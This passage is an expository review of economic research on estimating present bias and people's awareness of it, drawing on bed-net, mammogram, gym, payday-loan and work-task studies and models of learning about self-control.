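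The excluded variable was what people believed about malaria. Interviewers asked them to hold up zero to ten fingers to show how likely an adult was to catch it within a year without a net, with an untreated net, and with a treated net. Most thought treated nets were extremely effective.

The researchers could not observe who was naive, so they also needed a signal of each person's type. They asked people to choose between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. A quarter of the respondents reversed their preference at least once, switching to the later payment when both payments were moved further away. If these reversals are related to type, but unrelated to behavior among people of the same type, then the groups with and without reversals contain the same types in different proportions. The researchers can then infer how each type behaves by comparing the groups.

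The study estimates that 36 percent of people are time-consistent, 48 percent naive and 16 percent sophisticated. It estimates β at 0.06 for naifs and 0.16 for sophisticates, with a δ of almost 1 per six months. The median expected cost of a malaria episode in a working man was 2,330 rupees. For a naif with a β of 0.06, preventing a future episode is worth about 135 rupees today, which is less than the price of one net.

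The contract with both treatments was meant to appeal to sophisticates as a commitment device. Buyers treated 92 percent of these nets after six months, compared with 36 percent of those sold without treatments. Yet Mahajan and colleagues report that naifs bought this contract very slightly more often than sophisticates, who make up about 8 or 9 percent of the buyers of either contract. A sophisticate with such a low β gives little weight to the benefits of future treatments, and so has little reason to commit to them.

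The price also explains why a naif might choose the contract. It cost 30 rupees more, the price of two separate treatments, so people who expected to treat their nets anyway lost nothing by buying it. A learner that inferred sophistication from this purchase would be wrong about most buyers.

### How much the estimates depend on the assumptions

The shares of the three types are less informative than they look because the model, for simplicity, calculates them all from a single number ψ. It uses a formula from genetics that sets the shares at ψ² for time-consistent people, 2ψ(1 − ψ) for naifs and (1 − ψ)² for sophisticates. Once 36 percent of people are time-consistent, about 48 percent have to be naifs and 16 percent sophisticates. The formula also limits the share of naifs to at most one half.

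Preference reversals were also a weak signal of a person's type. The estimated share of naifs was 48.0 percent among people without reversals and 48.3 percent among people with them. All the payments were at least a month away, so someone biased only toward the immediate present would have had no reason to reverse their preferences.

Mahajan and colleagues also estimated the model under other assumptions:

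| Assumption | δ | β of naifs | β of sophisticates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model, same δ for everyone | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Time-consistent people may have a different δ | 0.99 for both groups | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Naifs and sophisticates have the same β | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| No differences in how much people like nets | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Signal and contract reveal type with certainty | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
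| Everyone is time-consistent | 0.01 | – | – |

In the second row, the naifs have the higher β. The standard errors in the main model are 0.06 and 0.07, and the model fits almost equally well when both types have the same β. The study therefore gives little reason to think that either type is more biased than the other.

Even the second row assumes that naifs and sophisticates have the same δ. Choices reveal the product βδ more directly than either factor, so when δ is near 1, β must account for nearly all of the impatience. If naifs had a δ of 0.5 per six months, the same product would imply a β of about 0.12. That is twice the estimate, but still far below the range of about 0.37 to 0.92 in the other studies that Mahajan and colleagues cite.

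The elicited beliefs matter in a similar way. If people told interviewers that nets were more effective than they thought, the learner would overestimate what they were giving up, and so underestimate β. A review of trials found that treated nets roughly halve the number of malaria episodes compared with no net, but many respondents said that treated nets would eliminate the risk. As a rough calculation, if a net is worth half as much to people as their answers imply, the β that explains their refusal doubles. For the naifs' true β to be 0.5, their answers would have to exaggerate the net's value almost ninefold. The model also doesn't account for households that lack the cash for a treatment, so it may count a lack of cash as present bias.

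Simulations by Mahajan and colleagues support the view that some households were time-inconsistent. When they simulated all three types but assumed that everyone was time-consistent, the estimated δ was much too low, as in the last row of the table. When they simulated only time-consistent people but assumed three types, the estimates of β fell below 1, but not nearly as low as those from Odisha. The evidence that many households were present-biased is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular β or for the share who were naive.

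### The dispute over mammograms

An earlier paper, *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Fang and Wang, 2010), tried to estimate β, δ and β̂ together without data on beliefs. It used a survey of American women aged 51 to 64, about 76 percent of whom had had a recent mammogram. One of its excluded variables was whether a woman's mother was still alive or had died after the age of 70. This helps predict the woman's own survival, but Fang and Wang assumed it does not affect how unpleasant a mammogram is.

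The estimates for women deciding whether to have mammograms were 0.72 for β, 0.72 per two years for δ, and 0.9999 for β̂, so the women appeared to be present-biased and almost completely naive about it. According to the model, about 78 percent would have mammograms if they foresaw their bias, and 82 percent if they had no present bias.

Some of the exclusion restrictions are doubtful. A woman whose mother died young may find a mammogram more frightening, or more reassuring. The study also treated health insurance as an excluded variable, although insurance may make the mammogram itself cheaper.

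The larger dispute is whether such data could reveal the three parameters even if every restriction held. Fang and Wang pointed out that β, δ and β̂ enter their equations in different combinations. In the version published in 2015, they also stated that, with enough exclusion restrictions, almost every data set the model could generate would identify all the parameters. Their proof relied on having more equations than unknowns.

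Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"*, showed that this statement has no content. In one of their examples, three measurements each equal the sum of the same two unknown numbers. This gives three equations in two unknowns, but the data determine only the sum.

They also explained where the proof goes wrong. In their example, the model can generate only data in which all three measurements are equal, a vanishingly small part of all conceivable data. The theorem behind the proof allows exceptions of that size. When a model has more equations than unknowns, the exceptions include every data set the model can generate, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

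The parameters may still be identifiable. Abbring and Daljord called the question open for partially naive people, and Abbring and colleagues think Fang and Wang's model may be identified after all. Mahajan and colleagues showed that partial naivety is only set-identified, but in a different model with three periods. Until someone settles the question, the estimate of β̂ might be one of several that fit the data equally well.

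### Identified, but hard to estimate

With a realistic amount of data, a learner can often estimate βδ well but not β and δ separately, even if both are identified and it knows the person is sophisticated.

Abbring and colleagues prove that two exclusion restrictions usually leave only a finite number of pairs of β and δ, and leave a single pair in a three-period problem with one restriction in each of the first two periods. But when they simulated choices by a million people with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.5, and repeated this 100 times, the estimates were spread out along the curve βδ = 0.4. That curve also includes a β of 1 with a δ of 0.4, and a β of 0.67 with a δ of 0.6.

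β and δ are interchangeable in most of the equation for the first period. They are distinguished only by the term that describes how the person's choice in the second period affects the third. In real data this term tends to vary with the others, so a learner has trouble isolating its effect.

In the bed-net example, the differences can be small. Suppose half of the people who expect no benefit from treatment buy a net. Among sophisticates who expect a benefit of 5, 65 percent would buy one if β = 0.5 and δ = 0.8, and 69 percent would if β = 0.41 and δ = 0.97. The learner needs to detect this four-point gap, but with 200 people in each group, the standard error of the difference between the groups would be about five percentage points.

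Estimating β̂ as well makes this harder. Fang and Wang tested their method on simulated people with β = 0.6 and β̂ = 0.7. With 12,500 observations, about as many as in the mammogram study, the estimates of β had a standard deviation of 0.16 and those of β̂ a standard deviation of 0.12. Both standard deviations are larger than the 0.1 difference between β and β̂ that makes these people naive.

Abbring and colleagues attribute the imprecision to relying on exclusion restrictions, which only indirectly capture preference reversals, the defining feature of present bias. They suggest looking for people who are willing to restrict their future options without getting anything for it now.

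## Evidence from predictions and from demand for commitment

People's predictions of what they will do and their willingness to restrict their own options are the two kinds of data that bear directly on β̂. Ordinary records of behavior contain neither, so a learner has to ask people about both.

### Three questions about the same work

Suppose someone will have the chance to do some tedious tasks next Tuesday. As in Laibson's example of the worker, doing e tasks takes e²/2 units of effort, the pay comes later and δ = 1, but here each task earns 40 units. A learner can ask:

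1. Today: how many tasks do you want to do on Tuesday? Effort and pay are both in the future, so the answer is 40 however biased the person is.
2. Also today: if you can choose again on Tuesday, how many will you choose then? The answer is 40β̂.
3. On Tuesday: how many do you want to do now? The answer is 40β.

| Planner | Wants in advance | Predicts | Chooses on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No present bias | 40 | 40 | 40 |
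| Naive (β = 0.8) | 40 | 40 | 32 |
| Partially naive (β = 0.8, β̂ = 0.95) | 40 | 38 | 32 |
| Sophisticated (β = 0.8) | 40 | 32 | 32 |

The first answer depends only on utilities. Dividing the third by the first gives β, and dividing the second by the first gives β̂.

This division works only if effort grows with the square of the number of tasks. If it grows with the cube, answers of 40, 38 and 32 imply a β of 0.64 and a β̂ of 0.90. The learner can vary the wage to find out which is right. Doubling the wage doubles the number of tasks in the first case, but increases it by only 41 percent in the second.

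The learner also has to assume that Tuesday turns out as expected, because someone with an unexpected deadline will do fewer tasks even if they aren't present-biased. Cerrone and colleagues cite work by Strack and Taubinsky showing that if we know only which option people preferred each time, different assumptions about news like this deadline can explain the same change of mind. Measuring how strong the preference is, for instance in money, can resolve this.

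### Augenblick and Rabin's experiment

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, asked 100 participants over seven weeks to choose how many transcription tasks to do at various wages, both immediately and on later dates. The participants also predicted their later choices. All the pay arrived after the work.

Participants chose 10 to 12 percent fewer tasks for immediate work than for work on any future date. Estimates of β ranged from 0.81 to 0.84, depending on the specification, and estimates of β̂ from 1.00 to 1.01. On average, participants were present-biased but predicted their choices as if they were not. Estimates for individuals are consistent with slight awareness of the bias. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that participants understood 9 to 18 percent of their bias, which at a β of 0.83 means a β̂ of about 0.97 or 0.98.

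Participants also wanted to do 4 to 12 percent fewer tasks when asked just after finishing some than when asked before starting. This effect can be as large as the present bias. A learner that collected predictions before a work session and choices after it could mistake tiredness for naivety.

*Asymmetric Naïveté*, a 2024 study by Fedyk, used a similar design but also asked participants to predict other people's behavior. The estimated β was 0.82, while participants' predictions implied a β of 1.03 for themselves and 0.87 for others. They evidently knew about present bias but thought it did not apply to them, so a learner cannot measure someone's β̂ by their general knowledge of self-control problems. Participants who showed this asymmetry most also tended to overestimate how much they would enjoy the task and how much time they would have, compared with others. Some of what looks like a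 wrong β̂ may therefore be a wrong forecast of the circumstances.

### Paying for accurate predictions

Experimenters often pay for accurate predictions so that people will think before they answer, but the payment can change the behavior they are predicting. Suppose the sophisticated planner in the table gets a bonus of 45 units for an exact prediction. They can use the prediction as a commitment device by predicting 40 instead of 32. On Tuesday, doing 40 tasks instead of 32 makes them 32 units worse off by that day's preferences, but the bonus is worth 0.8 × 45 = 36, so they do all 40. All three answers are now 40, and the learner concludes that the planner has no present bias, even though the bonus is less than 3 percent of what the planner earns from the tasks. A naive planner, who predicts 40 anyway, also does 40 to collect the bonus.

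Augenblick and Rabin addressed this by randomly assigning accuracy bonuses from $0.25 to $8.25. They found no evidence that larger bonuses changed the predictions or the later choices. They also argued that small bonuses should distort predictions only slightly when people know how much effort the work will take. The example suggests that the bonuses may have to be very small for this to hold, so the random assignment is the better defense. With 100 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of the bonuses, but in the example the bonus closes the gap between prediction and behavior, whereas the experiment found a gap. The experiment also reminded participants of their predictions before the final choice, which probably made a gap harder to find.

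Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, asked gym members to forecast their visits but did not pay them for accuracy. They argue that people with even a slight dislike of lying will tell the truth if they have nothing to gain from a false answer. They also point out that even small bonuses can distort predictions when people are uncertain how burdensome an activity will be, as with a trip to the gym.

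### Separate biases for effort and money

Augenblick and Rabin assumed that people discount effort and pay by the same β. If they do not, asking the three questions can lead to the wrong conclusion. Suppose someone discounts future effort with a β of 0.8 but has no present bias about money. On Tuesday they weigh the full pay against the full effort and do 40 tasks. A week ahead they discount only the effort, so they want to do 50. They correctly predict that they will choose 40, even if they don't know that they discount effort. The learner divides both the 40 tasks they chose and the 40 they predicted by the 50 they wanted, gets 0.8 for both β and β̂, and classifies them as sophisticated.

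Cerrone and colleagues avoid this by asking for a second prediction. On the first day of a three-day online experiment, participants predicted two choices they would make on day 2: how much work to do that day and how much to do on day 3. In the example, a naif would give the same answer to both, while a sophisticate would predict 40 for day 2 and 50 for day 3. The ratio of the two predictions gives β̂ for effort, whatever the person's bias about money.

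The study measured the bias about money by paying everyone on the evening of day 3, so pay was delayed for decisions on days 1 and 2 and nearly immediate for decisions on day 3.

| | β | β̂ |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 0.70–0.79 | 0.80–0.88 |
| Money | 0.93–1.09 | 0.95–1.04 |

The ranges cover different specifications. In the main specification, β̂ for effort is 0.80, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.53 to 1.07. That interval includes both full sophistication and full naivety, so the evidence for partial foresight is weak. When Cerrone and colleagues assumed a single β for effort and money, they estimated β at 0.71 and β̂ at 0.74, which would make participants look almost fully sophisticated.

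Another possible explanation for the finding about money is that people spend their pay later whether it arrives today or in two days. They would then discount it relative to today's effort in both cases, so the date of payment would make no difference and the single β would be a reasonable assumption. A learner does not have to know which explanation is right, because comparing two predictions gives the right β̂ for effort either way.

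Participants seem to have foreseen more of their bias than those in Augenblick and Rabin's study did. Cerrone and colleagues suggest this is partly because the gap between sessions was shorter, a day instead of a week. The stakes were also low, since participants earned about £1 for the tasks, on top of £9 for taking part. They received a 20 pence accuracy bonus if one randomly chosen prediction came within two jobs of their actual choice, on a scale from 3 to 13. Even a naif would usually have earned it, because present bias changed the average choice by only about half a job.

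Across individuals, the estimates of β for effort and for money had a correlation of 0.77, but the estimates of β̂ had a correlation of only 0.30. A learner can therefore infer little about how well someone foresees their impatience about money from how well they foresee their impatience about work.

### Naive participants who finished first

O'Donoghue and Rabin proved that a naif never does an unpleasant task earlier than a sophisticate with the same preferences. Cerrone and Lades (2017) tested this in *Sophisticated and naïve procrastination* and found the reverse. The participants were students at Royal Holloway in England, who could stuff envelopes on any one of three consecutive Tuesdays. They had to stuff 20 letters if they came on the first, 35 on the second and 60 on the third. Whichever day they came, they received a single payment of £8 one week after the last Tuesday.

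The researchers estimated each student's β from choices between earlier and later payments. They counted students with a β below 0.95 as present-biased. They called these students sophisticated if they said they were people who delay things, and naive if they said they were not. Of the 18 naifs, 72 percent came on the first Tuesday, compared with 39 percent of the 31 sophisticates.

Cerrone and Lades suggest that habit explains this. Ninety-seven percent of the sophisticates reported putting something off in the previous four months, compared with 56 percent of the naifs. Repeated procrastination may have taught the sophisticates about their bias and made them more likely to procrastinate again. The study could not test this explanation directly.

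A simpler explanation is that the labels were wrong. The naifs expected on average to come on date 1.39 and came on date 1.44. The sophisticates who did the task expected 1.89 and came on 1.86. Both groups predicted their behavior well, so comparing predictions with choices suggests that neither was naive about this task. The survey question may only have separated people who put work off from people who do not. β was estimated from choices about money, which may be a poor guide to impatience about effort. The measure also seems noisy, since 42 percent of the students appeared biased toward the future.

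The two groups also had different preferences, whereas the theorem applies to people with the same preferences. The average β was 0.75 for the naifs and 0.65 for the sophisticates. If effort is proportional to the number of letters, a naif should delay only if β is below 20/35, or about 0.57, and a sophisticate only if β is below 20/60, or about 0.33. The theory therefore predicts that a typical member of either group would come on the first Tuesday. Most of the sophisticates came later or not at all, which the theory cannot explain, and a busy week may be a better explanation than present bias. The experiment is only weak evidence against the theory, but it is a reason to be careful about classifying people with a survey question.

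### What people will pay for an incentive

A learner can also estimate β̂ from how much people value an incentive to behave better. Suppose a gym member forecasts 10 visits in the next four weeks if they earn $2 a visit, and 11 if they earn $3. Someone who expects no present bias values the extra dollar per visit at about $10.50, the average of the two forecasts. The eleventh visit adds little to this value because they would only just be willing to make it. Someone who foresees a bias values the extra dollar per visit more, because they expect to skip visits they would now like to make, and the higher payment would get them to make one more.

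Carrera and colleagues call this additional value the behavior change premium. If b is the long-run benefit of a visit and p is the payment, then approximately

premium = (1 − β̂) × (b + p) × (extra visits forecast).

When a member expects to be just willing to go, the effort equals β̂(b + p), but from today's perspective the visit brings b + p. The difference, (1 − β̂)(b + p), is what they gain by getting themselves to go. If the member would pay $12.50 for the extra dollar per visit, the premium is $2. With b at $7.50 and an average payment of $2.50, b + p is $10, so 1 − β̂ is 0.2 and β̂ is 0.8.

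Carrera and colleagues used this method with 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. With no payment for attending, members forecast 11.5 visits over four weeks but made 7.2. They were still willing to pay for motivation, valuing an incentive of $1 a visit at $18.30 on average, although they expected to earn only $12.92 from it. Using the forecasts, bids and attendance, the researchers estimate β at 0.55 and β̂ at 0.84, which means that members foresaw about a third of their bias.

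This approach has an advantage over comparing forecasts with attendance. Someone who overestimates their free time will also forecast too many visits, but that mistake alone gives them no reason to pay for motivation. But the calculation depends on the estimate of b, and people's bids are noisy. Positive and negative errors tend to cancel in the average, so the method is more reliable for a population than for one person.

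We could have inferred more from the gym contracts that DellaVigna and Malmendier studied if the buyers had also forecast their visits. A flat fee of $70 costs the same as seven visits on the ten-visit pass, so a member who forecasts nine visits expects to save money with the flat fee, while one who forecasts four is paying an extra $30 for something else, possibly motivation.

### Why people buy commitment contracts

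Carrera and colleagues also offered their participants a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went to the gym at least a set number of times. The second option can never pay more than the first, so economists usually see choosing it as a sign of sophistication. Sixty-four percent chose it when the threshold was 8 visits, 49 percent when it was 12, and 32 percent when it was 16.

But between 27 and 34 percent also accepted contracts that paid the $80 only if they went *less* often than a threshold. In the 2021 version, Carrera and colleagues report that about half of those who committed to more visits also committed to fewer. It is hard to explain both choices as attempts to stop skipping the gym. The participants were not careless, since only 3.5 percent failed an attention check. Some may have misjudged what the contracts were worth, and others may have felt pressure to accept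 an offer or trusted that the researchers would offer only something useful.

Even errors that are equally likely in both directions inflate demand for something few people want. If 5 percent of people want a contract and everyone chooses wrongly 10 percent of the time, 14 percent will take it, but only about a third of them will want it.

Greater foresight can also make a contract less attractive. Suppose a visit brings a benefit of $10, the effort is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $20, and the person can stake $5 on going. The last column shows what the contract is worth to people in advance, leaving out the β that applies equally to everything in the future.

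| Perceived present bias (β̂) | Expected chance of losing the stake | Value of the contract |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | −$1.88 |
| 0.8 | 40% | −$2.00 |
| 0.6 | 55% | −$2.38 |

Nobody should accept this contract, but the people who foresee the most bias have the most reason to refuse, because they expect to lose the stake more often. People who accept it by mistake will therefore tend to be less sophisticated. The gym experiment supports this. Randomly chosen participants saw their own attendance record and learned that members usually overestimate their visits. Their estimated β̂ fell from 0.86 to 0.78, and they became less likely to take contracts for more visits.

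In a 2021 study of hypertension care, Bai and coauthors used people's choices among commitment contracts to estimate how β and β̂ vary in a population. Carrera and colleagues point out that this required assuming that people faced no uncertainty and that nobody took a contract by mistake or because of social pressure. In the example above, a learner that made those assumptions would have to attribute every mistaken purchase to foresight.

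Some studies find that take-up of commitment is informative. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, found that people with more present bias about effort were more likely to want a binding commitment. Carrera and colleagues list other studies with the same result and two with the opposite one. Such a correlation shows that some present-biased people foresee a problem, but not how much of it they foresee.

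People who buy commitment can be far from fully sophisticated. In John's field experiment, *When Commitment Fails*, people on low incomes chose their own savings plan and a penalty for missing a payment. Fifty-five percent defaulted and lost money, perhaps because they had set penalties too small to stop them. Buyers can also be too pessimistic about their self-control. Bisin and Hyndman (2020), in *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment*, paid students to alphabetize long lists of words and let some of them set binding deadlines. Many did, but deadlines did not increase the number of tasks completed. Present-biased students with three tasks did about as well as unbiased students without deadlines, so the researchers conclude that some had underestimated their own self-control. Laibson notes that naive people may join restrictive organizations because the organizations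 have a good track record, without expecting to need the restrictions.

Buying a commitment shows at most that β̂ is below 1, not that β̂ equals β. Naifs bought the bed-net contract in Odisha about as often as sophisticates did, which suggests that when a product has other attractions, a purchase may not even show that β̂ is below 1. Refusing a commitment shows still less, since even sophisticates may prefer to stay flexible. A purchase is most informative when the buyer forecasts too few visits without the contract and enough with it, and turns down the opposite contract.

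### What a reward learner should ask first

A learner with limited time should start with the questions that reveal the most about utilities, β and β̂:

1. Ask for a choice in advance and a choice on the day about the same task, at several wages. These reveal the person's utilities and β. The choice on the day should be certain to count, because Reddinger (2025) finds far greater present bias when it is. Many experiments carry out only one of a person's choices, drawn at random. A learner could make the draw before asking for the immediate choice, and tell the person that this choice will count.
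2. Ask for two predictions, one about the choice on the day and one about what the person will choose that day for a later date. Together they reveal β̂ for that kind of task. The learner should ask both at the same time, before the person gets tired, with little or no reward for accuracy. Stated beliefs may still be too hopeful for a reason, since Koenig, Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Weizsaecker find that students' beliefs about the returns to studying shift in ways that help them study.
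3. Ask how much the person would pay for a slightly larger incentive. This gives a second estimate of β̂, and can help separate a misjudged bias from a misjudged schedule. It needs a forecast at each incentive level and is imprecise for one person.
4. Offer commitments in opposite pairs, at more than one price. Someone who accepts both members of a pair has revealed little about their self-control, but has helped the learner estimate how noisy their other choices are.
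5. Ask whether the person tends to procrastinate only if nothing else is possible. The answer may describe their past delays better than their β̂.

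## Whether people learn about their own present bias

An estimate of β̂ may not stay correct for long. A naive planner who always expects to exercise tomorrow gets evidence against that expectation every day they don't. Adults have had decades of such evidence, yet in experiments they still overestimate how much they will work. Either something stops them from learning, or they draw the wrong lesson from their lapses.

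The standard model can't be used to study whether people learn about their own present bias, because a planner who is certain of a wrong β̂ has no way to revise it. A model of learning has to let the person be uncertain about how present-biased they are.

### When commitment stops the learning

*Learning Self-Control* (Ali, 2011) models a person who is unsure how well they resist temptation and updates their belief about this by Bayes' rule. Before each decision, they can commit to an action or leave themselves free to choose.

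We can illustrate this with made-up numbers. Exercising brings a later benefit of 80, and each day's effort is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. A person who is free to choose exercises when the effort is less than 80β. They know that β is either 0.9 or 0.5. The values in the table are daily averages, judged without present bias.

| True β | Goes if free | Value of staying free | Value of being bound to go |
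|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 72% of days | 31.7 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 40% of days | 24 | 30 |

If the person thinks only about today's result, they stay free as long as they are at least 78 percent sure that β is 0.9. Suppose it is 0.9, and they start 90 percent sure of this. If they miss the first two days, which has about an 8 percent chance, they will be only 66 percent sure and will bind themselves from then on. Someone who is bound goes every day whatever their β, so they get no more evidence about it and never learn that they could have trusted themselves. A more patient person would experiment for longer, but could still give up too early.

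In this model, people cannot remain overconfident about their self-control. Someone with a β of 0.5 who makes no commitment will miss 60 percent of days and eventually conclude that they need one. The only lasting error is therefore to underestimate one's self-control.

A partial commitment can prevent this error too. Suppose the person pays a deposit and gets 40 units back on each day they exercise. With a β of 0.5, they would now go whenever the effort is below 80, which is what they would want in advance. With a β of 0.9, they would go every day. An observer can therefore still infer their β from their attendance.

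Ali proves that people eventually choose commitments as if they knew their own self-control, whatever they believed at first and however impatient they are, if the available commitments meet a general condition. The condition is that for any two people, one who would be best off fully bound and one who would not, some available commitment fully binds the first but leaves the second some choice. Saving meets this condition, because people who lock up part of their wealth set a minimum on their saving but remain free to save more. When the condition fails, some initial beliefs can lead to permanent overcommitment, at least in the main cases Ali studies.

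These results concern the long run, so beginners could still be very naive. Ali suggests another reason why the gym members studied by DellaVigna and Malmendier were slow to cancel. They were first-time customers, and a new member may keep a membership for a while to find out whether they will use it.

### Putting off learning

Ali's planner learns automatically. *Procrastination and Learning about Self-Control* (Christensen and Murooka, 2019) instead assumes that people learn about their self-control only if they set aside time to reflect on it. A present-biased person may put off this reflection like any other chore.

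Suppose β = 0.5 and δ is just below 1. A task costs 1 and brings a benefit of 3 one period later. The person must first spend a period reflecting, which costs 0.2. They are 90 percent sure that they will have no present bias in the future. Reflecting now and doing the task next period is worth 0.5 × (3 − 1) − 0.2 = 0.8. If they wait, they think there is a 90 percent chance that an unbiased future self will reflect next period and then do the task, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × (2 − 0.2) = 0.81. They therefore wait. Nothing has changed by the next period, so they wait again, and they never do the task or find out why they keep putting it off.

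Under hyperbolic discounting, people may put off reflecting on their present bias even if reflection takes no effort. They may prefer doing a task two periods from now to doing it one period from now, and reflecting now would lead them to do it sooner. In Christensen and Murooka's example of this, people delay reflection if they are more than six-sevenths sure that their future selves will be time-consistent. Quasi-hyperbolic planners don't have this reason to delay, because present bias does not affect how they compare two future dates.

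Someone who is impatient today has obvious evidence that they will probably be impatient tomorrow, but Christensen and Murooka assume in their model that people do not make this inference until they choose to reflect.

### Blaming lapses on bad luck

People may also notice their lapses and blame something else. In the exercise example, the person knew how much effort to expect. Suppose the effort might instead range from 32 to 132, perhaps because they have a demanding job. They start out 90 percent sure that their β is 0.9 and, independently, 80 percent sure that the effort is in the lower range. In fact their β is 0.5 and the effort is in the lower range, so they exercise on 40 percent of days.

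| Explanation | Initial probability | Predicted attendance | Probability after a long record |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.9, lower effort | 72% | 72% | 0% |
| β = 0.9, higher effort | 18% | 40% | 69% |
| β = 0.5, lower effort | 8% | 40% | 31% |
| β = 0.5, higher effort | 2% | 8% | 0% |

The two middle explanations predict the same attendance, so missed days never change their relative probability. The person's average estimate of β falls from 0.86 to 0.78 and stays there. They also never bind themselves, because staying free seems to them to be worth about 15 a day and being bound only about 8, although someone who knew the truth would choose to be bound.

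This example follows one of Ali's, in which people never find out how hard it was to take their past opportunities. If they get some information about this, the error eventually disappears, but it may take a long time. *It's not my Fault! Self-Confidence and Experimentation* (Hestermann and Le Yaouanq, 2019) describes another way people can discover the error. People who blame their circumstances have a reason to change them. If the person in the example took an easier job and still went on only 40 percent of days, they would know that the old job was not the problem.

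In *Misinterpreting Yourself*, Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2024) consider people who never revise β̂. These people remember what they did but not why, and they explain it by changing their beliefs about their tastes or circumstances. Suppose someone's enjoyment of n drinks a week is mn − n²/2, where m is 10, and each drink does 5 units of harm later. Their β is 0.5 and their β̂ is 0.8. When deciding how much to drink, they estimate m by averaging their long-run belief about it with that week's impression.

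At first they believe that m is 10, so they expect to have 10 − 0.8 × 5 = 6 drinks. They actually have 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 7.5, and conclude that they enjoy drinking more than they thought. This belief makes them drink more, which seems to confirm it. The process ends when they believe that m is 13. They then expect to have 13 − 0.8 × 5 = 9 drinks, and they do have (13 + 10)/2 − 0.5 × 5 = 9.

They now predict their drinking perfectly, but they drink more than the 7.5 drinks a sophisticate with the same tastes would have. An observer who compared their predictions with their behavior would call them sophisticated. Their mistake shows up only when something changes. For example, if the harm from each drink rises by 2 units, they expect to have 1.6 fewer drinks but at first have only 1 fewer.

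How much this harms people depends on what they are deciding. Heidhues and colleagues conjecture that it could even help someone deciding when to work. A person who keeps putting off work may conclude that they are usually very busy, so an average day seems like a good time to work.

### Learning from one's own effort

Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann (2019), in *Learning about One's Self*, tested how well people learn from a lapse. Their 187 participants had two work sessions, about a week apart, and could complete up to 40 screens of a tedious computer task in each. A few days before each session, they chose how many screens to commit to and estimated the probability that they would complete at least 20 if not bound by a commitment. The commitments had a 5 percent chance of being binding, and the analysis covers the 168 people who were not bound.

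| At least 20 screens | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted in advance | 70% | 58% |
| Predicted | 64% | 54% |
| Completed | 54% | 44% |

Before the first session, participants on average estimated a 61 percent chance that they would complete at least 20 screens in the second session. After the first session, they lowered this estimate to 54 percent.

Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann tested whether participants had revised their beliefs enough by first measuring how well results in the first session predicted results in the second. Of those who reached 20 screens in the first session, 73 percent also did so in the second, compared with 9 percent of those who fell short in the first. Applying Bayes' rule to participants' average initial estimate of 61 percent gives 85 percent after a success and 17 percent after a failure. Participants' own revised estimates averaged 84 and 19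 percent. They remained too optimistic only because they had been too optimistic at the start. Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann conclude in the published version, *Learning About One's Self* (2022), that such updating would eliminate naivety in the long run.

It is less clear that participants were learning about present bias. They predicted less work for the second session, but they also wanted to do less. The average prediction made just before each session was about 10 points too high, and it fell short of what participants wanted by a similar proportion both times. But individual predictions tracked individual effort more closely the second time, even among people who wanted to do the same amount. Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann take this as a sign of learning about self-control. Heidhues and colleagues reply that participants may have stayed naive and come to exaggerate how unpleasant the task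 was.

Participants also did not expect to learn much. Those who fell short in the first session had initially put their chance of success in the second at 37 percent on average. Their initial answers implied that falling short would lower this estimate to 30 percent, but it fell to 18 percent. People who underestimate how much a trial will teach them may commit themselves without one, or never try.

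### Experienced borrowers

Allcott, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*, studied people with much more practice, 1,205 payday loan borrowers at 41 lending centers in Indiana (J-PAL, *Understanding Borrowers' Decisions*). Payday loans are small, expensive loans due on the borrower's next payday, and many people take out another soon after repaying. Among borrowers who received no reward for staying out of debt, 70 percent predicted that they would borrow again and 74 percent did (Innovations for Poverty Action). But borrowers who had taken out three or fewer loans in the previous six months underestimated their chance of borrowing again by 20 percentage points. The other three quarters, who had borrowed more often, were right on average.

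Borrowers were also willing to pay a premium for an incentive to avoid future loans. Allcott and colleagues interpret this as a sign that borrowers were aware of their own time inconsistency.

This is consistent with people learning about themselves but doesn't show that they do, because the study compared different borrowers instead of following the same ones over time. People who take out many loans may have been more realistic from the start, or their borrowing may be easier to predict.

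The estimates of β and β̂ raise another doubt. Heidhues and colleagues point out that β was 0.73 and β̂ was 0.92 for inexperienced borrowers, while both were 0.86 for experienced borrowers. If experience had taught people their true β, β̂ should have fallen to about 0.73. If they had kept their β̂ but begun to exaggerate their need for money, an observer would mistakenly estimate a β close to 0.92. The actual figure of 0.86 matches neither prediction but is closer to the second. Experienced borrowers also overestimated how much a reward would reduce their borrowing, like the drinker who expects to cut back more than they do.

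Growing demand for commitment might be another sign of learning. Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann list a 2015 experiment by Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan among several that found both present bias and some demand for commitment. But persistent demand does not prove that people have learned the truth, because in Ali's model it may come from people who concluded too early that they lacked self-control. Ali suggests testing for this by temporarily subsidizing other commitments. If people's choices after the subsidy ends differ from their choices before it began, they had not finished learning.

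### Does self-knowledge carry over?

Whether learning carries over from one activity to another is also evidence about what people have learned. Someone who has learned their β from missed workouts should be able to use it when planning a diet, but someone who has learned only that workouts are exhausting should not.

In Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann's experiment, everyone first moved sliders to target positions on a screen. In the second session, about half of the participants switched to counting zeros in tables of digits. Their predictions improved about as much as those of people who kept the same task. This suggests that learning can carry over between tasks, but both tasks were tedious computer work, done a week apart at the same rates of pay.

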